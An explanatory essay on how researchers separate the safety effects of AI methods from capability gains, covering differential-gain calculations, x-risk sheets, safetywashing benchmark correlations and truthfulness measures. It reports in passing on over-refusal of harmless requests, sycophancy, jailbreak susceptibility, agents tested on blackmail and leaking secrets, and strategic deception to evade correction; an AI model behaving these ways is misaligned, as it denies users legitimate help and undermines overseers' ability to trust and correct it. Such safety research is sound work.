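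## How to measure what a single method does to safety and to capabilities

Anyone deciding whether to develop or publish a safety method needs some idea of its side effects. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend two steps. Researchers first measure how much the method improves their safety metric, for example the share of maliciously altered pictures that a classifier still labels correctly. They then test whether anyone could use the method to increase general capabilities, using indicators such as accuracy on ImageNet or scores in Atari games.

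A method's effect on capabilities is easy to measure badly. Checking only whether the safer model also became more accurate tests just one use of the method, and someone who wanted a more capable model might use it differently. A thorough check would include serious attempts to use the method to improve capabilities.

### A calculation for anomaly detection

More accurate image classifiers generally detect anomalies better, probably because a simple detector can flag images on which the classifier has low confidence. A good classifier is usually confident about familiar images, so low confidence is a clearer sign that an image is unfamiliar.

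Some methods improve detection directly. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and Mazeika developed with Thomas Dietterich, trains a detector on a varied collection of real anomalies, and the detector also gets better at detecting kinds of anomaly that were not in its training data. This needn't make the classifier any better at telling cats from dogs. Hendrycks and Mazeika's plot also includes a method that raises accuracy but makes the classifier no safer than its accuracy would predict.

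To compare such methods, one can subtract the improvement that greater accuracy would normally bring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point of accuracy normally brings 0.5 points of detection. Then:

differential gain = change in detection − 0.5 × change in accuracy

A method that adds 6 points of detection without raising accuracy has a differential gain of 6. If it also adds 10 points of accuracy, the differential gain is only 1, because the extra accuracy would have brought 5 of those detection points anyway. The last two columns of the table show the differential gain if the true trend is flatter or steeper than 0.5.

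| Change in detection | Change in accuracy | Gain if trend is 0.5 | Gain if trend is 0.3 | Gain if trend is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| +6 | +10 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| +3 | +10 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| 0 | −10 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

If a method doesn't affect accuracy, its gain is the same whatever the trend. This is a practical advantage of the strict rule, since a researcher who follows it doesn't have to estimate the trend. The method that adds 10 points of accuracy might be slightly better or slightly worse than the default, and we would need to know the trend more precisely to tell which.

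The bottom row shows a flaw in the formula. A method that makes a classifier 10 points less accurate and leaves detection unchanged gets a gain of 5, though it is not progress in safety. Researchers should therefore publish the change in safety and the change in capabilities along with the difference between them.

The same comparison can be made for AI agents. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general capability growth alone would predict, which is a large differential gain. But the review also notes that several of the field's most cited benchmarks needed substantial corrections after independent audits, so the trend for agents is probably less certain than the one for image classifiers.

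### What a sound test needs

To isolate a method's effect, the models being compared should share the same base model. If a researcher applies a new method to this year's model and compares the result with last year's, the difference includes everything else that changed. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) avoids this by comparing a safety-trained model with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the model it was built from. The trained model improved in both safety and general abilities. Its developers present this as a success under what they call the AI-45° Law, the principle that safety and capability should advance together. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, it is a success only if safety improved more than the added capability alone would have improved it.

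The two versions should also get equal amounts of computing. If the safety-trained model had more training than its base model, some of its improvement may come from the extra training, whatever the content. A fairer comparison would give the base model an equal amount of extra ordinary training.

More computing alone can make a chess engine more consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested whether the engine Leela Chess Zero contradicted itself, for instance by rating a position differently after they rotated the board in a way that did not affect the game. When the engine searched eight times as much per position, contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and on how large a contradiction had to be to count. If the fall was steady, each doubling of search cut contradictions by a factor of about 1.4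 to 1.9. A new method that doubled the search and cut contradictions by a third would therefore be hard to distinguish from letting the engine run longer.

A researcher should use several capability tests, because a method can leave one ability unchanged and improve another. But more tests also produce more false alarms. If ten independent tests each have a 5% chance of showing a false gain, the chance that at least one will is about 40%.

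Small tests can miss real gains. A score of 80% on a test of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so a real gain of 2 points could easily be reported as "no significant change in capabilities". With the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's standard validation set, the margin is about a third of a point. Anyone who claims to have followed the strict rule should say how large a side effect their tests could have missed.

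Researchers should report how widely ordinary models scatter around the trend, as well as the trend's slope. If models with the same accuracy commonly differ by 2 points in detection, a differential gain of 1 point means very little, while a gain of 6 points is probably real.

### The risk sheet

For side effects that are harder to measure, Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the x-risk sheet, a questionnaire of fifteen items that researchers can fill in and attach to a paper. Items 1 to 8 deal with the work's long-term effect on advanced AI, including which hazards it reduces and whether the results depend on strong assumptions. Item 15 is for anything else. Items 9 to 14 concern the safety-capabilities balance:

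| Item | Question for the researchers | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | In writing |
| 10 | How might it speed up general capabilities or the arrival of existential risks? | In writing |
| 11 | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | Tick box |
| 12 | Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning or helpfulness? | Tick box |
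| 13 | In people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question? | Tick box |
| 14 | Does it improve safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities? | Tick box |

A tick in items 11 to 14 counts against the work but isn't decisive. Item 13 is the least obvious. If clever or well-educated people tend to be much better at a skill, training an AI system in that skill may well make it more intelligent in general. By this standard, teaching a model to pass a medical exam looks more like capabilities research than teaching it not to be cruel does.

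Item 10 is meant to make researchers argue against themselves, but none of the fifteen items requires a number. In item 9, researchers can just argue that their work improves safety and has no appreciable side effects, so someone can complete the whole sheet without doing either step of the measurement procedure.

### How researchers have filled it in

Hendrycks and Mazeika published five completed sheets as examples. Two are for papers they had helped write, and three are for other people's.

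One of those three is about adversarial training, in which an attacker slightly alters each training picture to confuse the network as much as possible, and the network learns to label it correctly anyway. In item 9, Hendrycks and Mazeika say that this makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures and takes considerably more compute, and they conclude that it directly improves the balance between safety and capabilities. In item 10, however, they mention that other research on adversarial training had improved the overall performance of language models. They call this a one-off with limited potential for further gains, and leave item 12 unticked because the language model results came from a different paper.

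The sheet for the Jiminy Cricket games contains a more direct admission. Hendrycks, Mazeika and their colleagues labelled the possible actions in 25 text adventure games as morally good or bad, so that researchers could measure whether an AI agent behaved well while playing. To finish their experiments in a reasonable time, they modified Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library, to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. They acknowledge in item 10 that this "contributes to general capabilities research," but explain that the effect was small because other tools already gave similar speedups. They leave item 12 unticked, although "efficiency" is one of the goals it lists.

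In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), including Hendrycks and Mazeika, filled in a sheet for their own work on reading and changing a model's internal activity. In item 9 they write that the method is "not improving general capabilities in any broad way" because the underlying model stays the same and they only adjust its behaviour. Yet they report in the introduction a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

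The two statements are compatible if the method only brings out knowledge the model already had. But a model that answers more questions correctly is still more useful. The claim depends heavily on the word "broad", and Zou and colleagues could have supported the claim in the sheet with scores on general tests before and after the change. The only danger they name in item 10 is that progress might make people less worried about deceptive AI and so encourage developers or countries to race. That is a good example of false confidence, but it is unrelated to the gain on TruthfulQA.

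Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) were much more open about their doubts in *The Expertise Problem*. They studied RLHF with several human teachers who know about different things, using simulated teachers to compare pairs of attempts at simple tasks. Asking the teacher who knew most about each pair helped. On a walking task, it raised the average final reward from 259 to 890.

In their sheet, Daniels-Koch and Freedman say that better RLHF may speed up development of the most advanced systems and bring forward the risks from them. It may also reduce the expertise needed to train an AI system, so more people could misuse one. They refer readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the case against their own position. They expect this kind of research to reduce existential risk overall, but say they are uncertain.

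Their experiments also show a case where the two-step procedure fails. The reward measures both how well the system does what people want, which could serve as the safety metric, and how well it walks. Both steps would produce the same number, so there would be nothing to subtract.

### Whether researchers can judge their own side effects

In four of their five example sheets, Hendrycks and Mazeika name a way the work could do harm, then explain why the harm is probably small or outweighed. For Neural Cleanse, a method for finding hidden behaviours in a network, they write that reliable tools of this sort could lead armed forces to trust AI more and put it in weapons, but that armed forces would have strong reasons to build AI weapons anyway. The fifth sheet, for a mathematical paper on why AI systems might seek power, has "N/A" under item 10.

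Some of these explanations are good. If other tools already made GPT-2 just as fast, the Jiminy Cricket team's version changed very little. But researchers who want to leave a box unticked can usually find a reason, and they know readers will judge their paper partly by its sheet. The sheets are therefore useful for finding out which side effects researchers have thought of, but much less so for judging how large those effects are.

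Even a self-serving answer has some value, because others can check it later. For example, readers could compare the prediction that adversarial training had limited potential in language models with what has happened since 2022. Independent reviewers could also fill in items 10 to 14, which would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though they would know less about the method.

A similar problem arises when regulators compare what companies spend on safety and on capabilities. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) collected experts' views on possible safety measures, including one based on this comparison. Experts often worried that the two kinds of work would be hard to define and that companies could game the measure. Several wanted external oversight or incentives. A graduate student using a questionnaire also has to decide what counts as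 safety, but a company with millions of dollars at stake has more reason to choose a convenient definition.

Thinking about side effects occasionally changes what researchers publish. Fluri and colleagues wrote in item 9 of their sheet, "We intentionally remove all AI capabilities ideas from the paper." This selective secrecy may have done some good, but readers can't tell what they left out, or whether a capabilities researcher would have wanted it.

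### How widely researchers use the sheets

In 2022, a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, offered $50,000 in awards to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI (*NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*). The awards may account for some of the sheets from that year.

The papers that include the sheet are quite varied. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) uses it to argue that better forecasts could help political leaders make decisions and so reduce the risk of conflict. The case is awkward because "general prediction" is the first of the goals listed in item 12. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe research on improving leaders' judgement as tentative, and say it would be less worthwhile if its capabilities externalities proved hard to avoid.

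Hou and Green (2023) completed a sheet for *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem*, which has no technical method. The paper proposes thinking about human values at the level of individuals, organisations, nations and the world. They could only support their answer to item 9 with an argument, because there was no model to test.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) includes a sheet for work on unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a model after training. The sheet's answer to item 9 is unusually convincing because a method designed to remove abilities is unlikely to add many.

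Completed sheets are hard to find in papers published after March 2024. Researchers may still be using them, since a sheet in an appendix is easy to miss, but the practice does not appear to have become a normal part of publishing AI research. The known examples are too few and too self-selected to show whether filling in a sheet leads researchers to choose better projects.

### What testing one method misses

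A test of a method can't measure what other people will do with the idea behind it. Anthropic's research on induction heads described how existing models work and didn't improve any of them, so both steps of the procedure would have shown no gain in capabilities. Different researchers later drew on that work to design H3. Similarly, a test of adversarial training on images would have shown a loss of accuracy and missed the gains in language models.

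Item 10 can capture some of this if researchers are imaginative enough, and it works best when the new use is close to the old one. A researcher who trains image classifiers to resist attacks might well wonder what the same technique would do to a language model, but the step from induction heads to H3 was much harder to foresee.

The measurements also leave out commercial value, such as the extra sales of a more robust classifier. The sheet refers to money only in item 8, where researchers tick a box if their approach strongly trades off against intelligence, other general capabilities or "economic utility". Hendrycks and Mazeika included this item to identify methods with a high alignment tax. Researchers leave the box blank for a method that makes AI more profitable, and no item in the section on balance counts the extra profit against the method.

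Some effects appear only in larger models. Suppose that a safety method lowers accuracy by 1 point in a model with 1 billion parameters, makes no difference at 10 billion and raises accuracy by 1 point at 100 billion. A university group that could afford only the smallest model would report an alignment tax, while a company that used the method on the largest would get a capability gain. Such mistakes can be large. Christiano, for example, underestimated how big a model his own methods would need.

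In item 5, researchers must state whether they demonstrated their findings on leading-edge tasks or models. Daniels-Koch and Freedman answered that theirs were unrealistically simple. This item is about whether the safety benefit will hold up, but the same doubt applies to the side effects. Finding no capability gain in a small experiment is weak evidence that there would be none in a model a hundred times larger.

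Testing a method on models of several sizes can reveal a side effect that grows steadily with size. It can't rule out a sudden change in models larger than those tested, and few researchers outside the leading companies can afford to test models that large. Those companies can run the test, but they would probably be pleased to find a capability gain.

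## Which safety benchmarks rise with general capability

A company that announces a new model usually reports its score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. It seldom publishes a before-and-after test of each safety method it used, so readers have to work out whether a higher score comes from safety work or just from a more capable model. If more capable models have nearly always scored higher on that benchmark, a new record is weak evidence of safety work.

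*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for this pattern across many safety benchmarks. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who both worked on the study, had illustrated their argument in 2022 mainly with image classifiers, and the study gave them broad measurements for it.

### From a table of scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues tested 26 openly available chat models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen 1.5. They also tested 27 base models, which have had pretraining but not the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Their method has four steps:

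1. Put the models' scores on capability benchmarks into a matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The study used twelve benchmarks, covering subjects such as common sense, medicine and mathematics.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every benchmark has the same spread.
3. Find the first principal component, the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. A model's value on it is its *capabilities score*.
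4. Rank the models by capabilities score and by the safety benchmark, oriented so that higher means safer. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings is the benchmark's *capabilities correlation*. It is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is the method with four models, two capability tests, two safety tests and invented scores:

| Model | Knowledge test | Maths test | Capabilities score | Ethics test | Refusal test |
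|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40 | 20 | −1.65 | 55 | 90 |
| X | 50 | 40 | −0.45 | 50 | 70 |
| Y | 70 | 30 | 0.07 | 65 | 60 |
| Z | 80 | 70 | 2.03 | 90 | 80 |

The knowledge scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 15.8, so model W's standardised knowledge score is −1.26. Its standardised maths score is −1.07. Because there are only two tests and they are positively correlated, each has a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.71, in the first principal component. W's capabilities score is therefore 0.71 × (−1.26 − 1.07) = −1.65. With more tests, the weights usually differ, and tests that correlate more strongly with the others get larger weights.

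For *n* models without ties, the rank correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

On the ethics test, W and X swap places and the other two keep theirs. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. On the refusal test, the squared differences add up to 14, so the correlation is −40%.

Four models are far too few for a study. If the ethics scores were random, 4 of the 24 possible rankings would give a correlation of 80% or more. With 26 unrelated models, chance would produce a correlation stronger than about 39%, positive or negative, only one time in twenty. The actual uncertainty is larger because eight of the 26 chat models belong to the Qwen 1.5 family and so aren't independent.

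In the real data, the first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in capability scores among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so a single number captured most of the differences in capability. Among base models, the ranking by capabilities score also closely matched the ranking by training compute, with a correlation of 96.5%.

### Results for the models of 2023 and 2024

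Ren and colleagues used two comparisons to decide what counts as a high correlation. Maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%, and pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average. A safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capability ranks models much as another capability benchmark would. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 40% as low.

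The table gives the main results for chat models.

| Area | Scores rose with capability | Scores had little relation to capability, or fell |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user preferences | MT-Bench 78.7%, Chatbot Arena 62.1% | |
| Machine ethics | ETHICS 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI −49.9%, sycophancy −66.8% |
| Scalable oversight | QuALITY 88.8%, GPQA 77.7% | |
| Bias | BBQ Disambiguated 76.8%, Winogender 75.6% | Discrim-Eval 33.2%, CrowS-Pairs 28.5%, BBQ Ambiguous −37.3% |
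| Robustness | ANLI 81.5%, AdvGLUE 65.5% | Three sets of jailbreaks, −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Weapons-related knowledge | | WMDP −81.1% to −87.5% |

MT-Bench uses a language model to grade conversations, and in Chatbot Arena people vote between two anonymous models. Both are meant to measure user preferences, but a company could probably have raised either score by training a larger model. Training compute predicted MT-Bench rankings about as well as the capabilities score did.

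More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral considerations in everyday situations. But they were also more sycophantic, meaning they more often gave the answer the user seemed to want. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may rise with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour may not. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring whether it holds.

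Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Its researchers often use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. Models' scores on both rise with general capability. Ren and colleagues conclude that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged ways of making models more capable, but these correlations don't fully support that. An experiment could use GPQA questions to measure how often a non-expert catches a model's mistakes, which the correlations don't cover.

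BBQ tests for social stereotypes with two kinds of questions. In the ambiguous questions, the passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say that it can't tell. In the disambiguated questions, the passage gives the answer, so the model mainly needs to read well. BBQ includes the disambiguated questions only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported scores on them as a safety result for its Gemma models.

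More capable models scored higher on some older robustness tests, which consist of questions that fooled earlier models. But jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to break its developer's rules, also worked somewhat better on more capable models. Results for image classifiers were similarly split, with scores on naturally difficult photographs correlating with ordinary accuracy at 97.9% and resistance to deliberately altered pictures correlating at −41.8%.

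WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. More knowledge counts as less safe, so the strongly negative correlations mean that more capable models knew more. A correlation of −87.5% counts as "low" under the 40% threshold, even though it shows that WMDP scores are closely tied to capability. WMDP is close to an ordinary knowledge test with its scale reversed. A developer can't use it for safetywashing, though, because a more capable model scores worse unless somebody removes the knowledge.

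Ren and colleagues found that around half of the benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, closely tracked capability. This fraction applies only to the benchmarks they chose and can't be extended to safety research as a whole. They left out anomaly detection, trojans and transparency because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. Those are largely the topics Hendrycks had given Christiano as examples of safety research without capability gains, so the study doesn't test his best examples.

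### How safetywashing happens

Ren and colleagues describe three causes of safetywashing. People may accept research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. Companies may report benchmarks that rise with capability to look responsible, especially when they face public pressure or regulation. Researchers may describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants. These explanations are plausible, but the correlations show only that safetywashing would be easy, and can't show how often each cause operates.

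The study makes three recommendations:

- People who introduce a safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation.
- Designers should look for safety properties that don't simply rise with capability.
- Developers should claim better safety only if they have made differential safety progress, and should check the correlations again as training methods change.

Ren and colleagues don't expect instructions on how to use a benchmark properly to be enough. Early research on how accurately classifiers label blurred or noisy pictures used measures that adjusted for ordinary accuracy, but later researchers gradually moved away from those measures. Ren and colleagues would rather build the adjustment into the benchmark, so that developers can't leave it out.

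The title of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024) refers to Richard Sutton's observation that AI methods that can exploit growing computing power tend to overtake those that work best with a fixed amount. In the paper, adamk, Ren and colleagues argued that if larger models will solve a safety problem anyway, safety researchers should leave it to capabilities researchers and work on problems that scale doesn't solve. Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly when it excluded hallucinations from part of its 2025 call for proposals.

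The post adds that if AI systems start to automate AI research, safety teams may have little computing power and shouldn't use it on goals that amount to making models smarter. It limits the argument to benchmarks that researchers try to raise scores on. A test that checks whether a model has reached a dangerous level of some ability can be useful no matter how closely its scores track general capability.

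Both publications also criticise alignment theory, by which they mean using chains of abstract argument to decide which experiments matter. Ren and colleagues list plausible arguments for and against most areas, then show that benchmarks within one area can have opposite correlations with general capability. This is good evidence that researchers can't predict these correlations from arguments alone. It is weaker evidence against the theorists' main concerns, many of which involve failures that the benchmarks don't capture. Ren and colleagues likewise write that if such failures persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them.

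### What a correlation across models can't show

A capabilities correlation describes differences among existing models, and the effect of a single method may not follow it. Training on moral examples might raise a model's ETHICS score without improving its maths, even though ETHICS correlates with capability at 82.2%. Jailbreak resistance had a negative correlation, but a method that achieves it by making the model reason more carefully might also improve the model's maths. To measure a method's effect, researchers still need to compare the same model with and without it.

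A high correlation also doesn't show that a problem will disappear soon enough. Suppose each new model gives dangerous advice 20% less often than the last, but people use it three times as much. Every more capable model is safer per answer, so the correlation is 100%, but the total amount of dangerous advice grows by a factor of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 with each model.

Rank correlations don't measure the size of each improvement. In the four-model example, model Z could score 66 on the ethics test instead of 90 and the correlation would still be 80%. The size matters because if scores barely change as models become more capable, the effect of a good safety method can still be noticeable, however high the correlation. In the comments on adamk and colleagues' post, a reader called nostalgebraist suggested reporting how much scores vary between models alongside the correlation, or else using only the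 slope, which shows how far a safety score rises with capability. adamk largely agreed.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good either, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation of about zero. A real example comes from R-Judge, in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, scored the same R-Judge answers in several ways. One measure, the share of safe records that a model correctly called safe, had a correlation of only 16% with MMLU, a broad knowledge test. But a model that called every record safe would get a perfect score on that measure.

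R-Judge's official measure, F1, combines how many of the unsafe records a model finds with how often its warnings are right. F1 correlated with MMLU at 76%. It has the opposite flaw, since a system that labelled every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models. Neither correlation would have revealed these problems, which can be found only by checking what the scoring rewards.

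The most serious difficulty is that developers don't apply the same safety training to every model. Another commenter on the 2024 post, shash42, pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and may have had more safety work. That work could make safety scores rise with capability. shash42 added that someone could lower a benchmark's correlation with capability by choosing which models to include.

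The overall correlation can be misleading. In an invented example, a careless developer has three weak models with safety scores of 40, 38 and 36, and a careful developer has three stronger models with scores of 90, 88 and 86, both listed from least to most capable. Each developer's models become less safe as they become more capable, yet the correlation across all six is +54%.

Ren and colleagues' results show that training can change the correlations. Among base models, the correlation between capability and resistance to the three sets of jailbreaks ranged from −61.5% to −79.2%, much more negative than among chat models. On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the correlation was 30.8% for base models and −37.3% for chat models. The two groups share many of the same underlying models, so the chat models' later training likely explains much of the difference.

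adamk replied to shash42 that correlations don't show cause and may not persist in more capable models or in models with new safety training. He thought the method made most sense when applied to models trained in similar ways, or even to a single family. That would remove some of the confounding, but a family often contains only a handful of models, which makes chance results more likely.

A high correlation between a safety benchmark and capability can result from safety work that somebody has to continue, which complicates the advice to leave some problems to scale. adamk and colleagues hope for training methods that make as many safety properties as possible rise with capability. If researchers found such a method for jailbreak resistance and every company adopted it, jailbreak resistance would correlate highly with capability. Safety researchers could then move on, as Ren and colleagues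 suggest, but only as long as companies kept using the method and it kept working.

### Re-tests on newer models

The idea of a single capabilities score has held up fairly well. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that the first principal component explains 79.4% of the variance in recent leading models' scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also finds a general factor, but almost no correlation between a coding test and a hard knowledge test. Some pairs of tests there had as few as five models in common, so the weak correlation may be due to chance. If it is real, a safety method could improve coding a lot while barely changing a capabilities score based mostly on knowledge.

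In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) carried out the broadest re-test of safety benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. They asked whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing rank models alike, and whether those meant to measure different things rank them differently.

Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability than to other tests with the same label. More capable models tended to do worse on the privacy and unsafe behaviour tests. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks. The main patterns appeared both in the 27 models released before October 2024 and in the 26 released later.

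Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks scored by a language model tended to produce similar rankings of models, whatever the benchmarks were supposed to measure. Some of the contrast in the 2024 study between multiple-choice ethics questions and jailbreak tests may therefore come from how they were scored. Scoring can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench is also scored by a language model and still tracked capability closely.

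The correlation between general capability and jailbreak resistance has changed the most. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU and GPQA and found a correlation of +8% across 21 models from 2024 and 2025. When they expanded the group to 41 models, the correlation rose to +34%, with a 95% interval from +3% to +60%. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues used different jailbreaks from Ren and colleagues. Still, neither figure supports the earlier finding that more capable chat models resist jailbreaks less well.

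Wang and colleagues found that models with similar capability had different safety scores depending on who made them, possibly because of differences in safety training. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gives 14 models safety scores ranging from 0.17 to 1.00. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 0.89, behind only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This suggests that size alone doesn't determine the score. But the benchmark gives full marks for refusing, so it doesn't measure whether a model also answers harmless questions.

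Models often score well on refusal benchmarks by refusing too many requests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on two leading refusal benchmarks had correlations of between −67% and −77% with scores on a test of answering harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found the same trade-off. A developer can therefore raise a model's refusal score without making it more capable, but the model may then answer fewer harmless requests, an alignment tax that the capabilities correlation doesn't show.

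Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to describe the differences between models: strictness of refusal, truthfulness, and harm that depends on context. A single factor explained only 47% of the variance, compared with 77% for all three. At least on these benchmarks, then, there is no single safety score to set against the capabilities score, and a model's balance between the two depends on which safety property one chooses.

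AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, may avoid doing harm only because they aren't competent enough to do it. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) evaluates eight agents that operate phones. Their general capability correlated at 91% with one measure from the evaluation but at only 24% with a conditional safety score. With so few agents, neither figure is precise, but they show how much the correlation can depend on the measure.

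Wang and colleagues also warned that small groups of models can mislead. With seven models, they seemed to find a trade-off between doing well on R-Judge and refusing harmful agent tasks, with a correlation of −64%, but with 18 models the correlation was +2%. They then tested whether models would avoid blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, more capable ones tended to do worse, with a correlation of −44%, but this weakened to −16% across 40 models.

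The table compares the 2024 results with the later evidence.

| Result in 2024 | Later evidence | Has it held? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of moral knowledge track capability | Desai and colleagues find that ethics benchmarks are closer to capability than to one another | Yes |
| BBQ's disambiguated questions track capability | Desai and colleagues find that BBQ accuracy is closer to reasoning than to bias | Probably |
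| Most other bias benchmarks have low correlations | Desai and colleagues find that bias benchmarks as a group are closer to capability than to one another | Doubtful |
| GPQA is a capability test | Wang and colleagues use it as one | Yes |
| More capable chat models resist jailbreaks less well | Wang and colleagues find +8%, then +34%, with different jailbreaks | Probably not |

The strong link between capability and weapons-related knowledge should persist unless developers keep that knowledge out of their models or remove it. If they do so mainly in their most capable models, the safety benchmark's correlation with capability could even become positive, as shash42 pointed out.

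Sycophancy is harder to predict. adamk and colleagues noted in 2024 that TruthfulQA had been less correlated with scale among weaker models, and thought sycophancy might change in the same way, with its correlation of −66.8% rising as models improved. Anyone who chose to work on sycophancy in 2024 because scale was making it worse would have to keep checking whether this was still true.

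## Truthfulness research: separating accuracy, calibration and honesty

Truthfulness in an AI system can mean accuracy, calibration or honesty. A model is *accurate* if its statements match the world, *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right (about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct), and *honest* if its statements match what it believes. AI companies already work hard on accuracy, so whether truthfulness research adds anything to safety depends largely on which of these properties it improves.

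### One question and four models

The table shows how four invented models might respond to the question "Was the poverty rate in the United States above 5% in 2020?" The rate was 11.4%, so the correct answer is yes.

| Model | What it believes | What it says | How often it is right at that confidence | Accurate? | Calibrated? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Yes | "Yes, I'm 99% sure" | 70% | Yes | No | Yes |
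| Q | No | "No, I'm 60% sure" | 60% | No | Yes | Yes |
| R | Yes | "No", in a press release for a politician | States no confidence | No | Can't tell | No |
| S | No | "Yes", to please a user | States no confidence | Yes | Can't tell | No |

A single answer isn't enough to judge calibration, so the table includes each model's wider record. Model S lies, but its answer happens to be true. Someone who checked only accuracy would prefer S to Q, even though Q, unlike S, can be trusted to report what it thinks.

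Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty rather than accuracy, because improving accuracy clearly advances general capabilities. They rate honesty as the more promising of the two, giving it three points out of three for both importance and neglect. They give research on making a model's uncertainty well calibrated and easy to understand two points for importance and one for neglect.

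They also care about calibration and honesty for different reasons. They compare a model's confidence to the dials in a chemical plant, where operators who learn that the dials are unreliable ignore them and miss real warnings. Honesty matters to them mainly because a system that can deceive people strategically could hide its plans until it was too late to correct it. They hope researchers will learn to detect when a model's internal representations contradict its output.

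### What TruthfulQA measures

Researchers often use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, to study truthfulness and deception. Ren and colleagues (2024) found that chat models' scores on its multiple-choice version had an 81.2% correlation with their general capabilities. Training compute predicted the scores about as well, with a correlation of 83.1%.

TruthfulQA scores also rose with capability among the base models in the 2024 study, with a correlation of 69.7%, so the relationship doesn't depend on chat training. Chat training may have strengthened it, since scores rose more steeply with capability among chat models. Larger models did at first do worse on TruthfulQA because they repeated misconceptions in their training text, but still larger ones reversed the trend.

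A model can give a wrong answer on TruthfulQA because it has learned a misconception as fact, or because it repeats the misconception despite having learned the truth. The first is a failure of accuracy and the second a failure of honesty, but both lower the score equally. It is therefore hard to tell whether Zou and colleagues made a model more accurate or more honest when they raised its score by changing its internal activity.

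### Why the Brier score follows accuracy

Calibration seems easier to separate from accuracy, but that depends on how it is measured. A common measure is the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the model's confidence in its answer and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) over many yes-or-no questions. A lower score is better.

Another measure is *root-mean-square calibration error*. To calculate it, researchers group answers by the model's confidence, such as all those given 80%, and find the difference between that confidence and the share of the group's answers that are right. They square each difference, average the squares over all answers and take the square root.

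Ren and colleagues measured how strongly the Brier score and root-mean-square calibration error correlate with accuracy, counting lower error as better. For language models on MMLU, the correlations were 95.5% for the Brier score and 20.1% for calibration error. For image classifiers on ImageNet, they were 98.5% and 15.2%.

The Brier score behaves this way because it is the sum of two terms. If *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is the share of answers at that confidence that are right, then:

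Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

The first term, calibration, is the square of the root-mean-square calibration error. The second term, *refinement*, doesn't depend on how well the stated confidence matches reality. It is largest when the model is right half the time and falls to zero when the model is always right.

The table applies the formula to three models that each give the same confidence for every answer.

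| Share of answers right | Stated confidence | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 100% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
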